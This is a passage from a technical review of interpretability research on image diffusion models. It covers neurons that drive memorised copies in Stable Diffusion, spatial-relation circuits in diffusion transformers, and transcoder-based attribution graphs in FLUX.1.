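For exact copies, the median number of neurons left was four, and 28 captions had only one. Two neurons accounted for 17% of the captions that produce exact copies. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. Turning off the selected neurons lowered the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while turning off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80.

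The procedure finds a small set of neurons whose removal stops the copying, but other sets might work too. The researchers say these neurons only trigger the copying, and other parts of the UNet, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out.

To bring the pictures back after such neurons are gone, *Finding DoRI* adjusts the encoded prompt directly, using gradients that make the edited model better at reconstructing the memorised image. The same test on Wanda, a method that removes individual weights from feed-forward layers, gave a similar result:

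| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images copied from the original caption (%) | Images copied after adjusting the encoded prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| Wanda | 0 | 72 |

With enough adjustment, a generator might draw almost any picture, but the 50 steps the researchers allowed reproduced almost no images that the model had not memorised. Reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps. The copies therefore seem to come from something the edited models had kept.

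They also started from 100 random encodings and reached the same memorised image from every one. During the first denoising step, the activations for these encodings differed about as much as those for captions of different images. In the first layer, where NeMo finds most of its neurons, the sets it selected for two encodings had an overlap of only about 0.6.

This is strong evidence that no single route leads to a memorised picture, but weaker evidence that the picture itself is spread through the weights. NeMo and Wanda both select weights using activations, so they will select different weights for different routes even if all the routes end in the same weights. Fine-tuning the entire model reduced the share of recoverable images to 2% without lowering image quality, but that doesn't show that every weight had to change.

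The two results are compatible if a few neurons connect a caption to an image that the model can also produce in other ways. Timing may also matter. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that memorised captions concentrate attention on a few trigger words, and that in the last denoising steps attention concentrates on the end-of-prompt marker. Neither NeMo nor DoRI shows how the neurons, the attention patterns and the layers that produce the image work together.

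### Circuits in diffusion transformers

Lin and colleagues called circuit extraction an open problem. About a year later, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) found circuits in small models that they had trained from scratch to draw two objects in a given arrangement (*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*). When the words in the prompt were represented by random vectors, one cross-attention head read the spatial relation from the prompt and another read the attributes of each object. The two heads passed the relation to the image in two stages.

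With a T5 encoder, the model learned a different circuit. T5 had already combined information about the relation and the objects, so the image generator could get both from a single text token. The division of work between heads therefore depends on how the text encoder has already processed the prompt. A search that finds a "relation head" in one model could fail in another that does the same task equally well.

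Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a full-size generator that needs only four denoising steps. They worked on its first 16 blocks, where text and image tokens have separate MLPs but share attention. A neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder. It predicts the MLP's output from its input, using many more units but only a few at a time:

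$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, adjusted for the denoising step. Each number in $z$ is the activation of one "feature", which ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as a cat's eyes.

To explain why a feature is active in a particular run, Mazur and colleagues hold the attention weights and the scale of the normalisation at their values from that run. The remaining path from earlier features to the chosen one is then linear, so its input is an exact sum:

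$$h^* = b + \sum_s A_s$$

An earlier feature's contribution, $A_s$, is its activation times the strength of its connection to the target. Other contributions come from the original text and image vectors and from the transcoders' errors. The program repeats the calculation for the most influential sources, then for their sources, and builds a graph whose connections can cross between text and image. Building one graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 processor.

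The graphs suggest how parts might act together, and the researchers tested this by strengthening or weakening features and looking at the final picture. Ten of these experiments used annotators who didn't know which pictures came from an altered run. In one, the researchers tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same number of changes allowed, features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. This second comparison is more important because it shows that the graph's connections provide useful information beyond a list of active features.

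The graphs also showed that the main influence shifted from the prompt to the partly denoised image as denoising progressed. This result held in FLUX.1[dev], and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed the same tendency. Yamamoto and colleagues found a similar shift in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using a different method, so the choice of method is unlikely to explain all of it.

Among the studies of full-size image generators covered here, *DifFRACT* comes closest to showing how the parts combine, but each graph covers only one feature at one denoising step. The graphs leave out the 38 blocks in which text and image tokens share weights, although these blocks still run during the tests. The researchers chose their examples through exploration, looking at roughly 2,000 features, building about 150 graphs and pursuing those that suggested a testable explanation.

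Holding attention fixed also means that the graph includes the features that supplied the information but leaves out those that directed attention to it. The graph can therefore show how "red" reached the door, but not why the network attended to "red".
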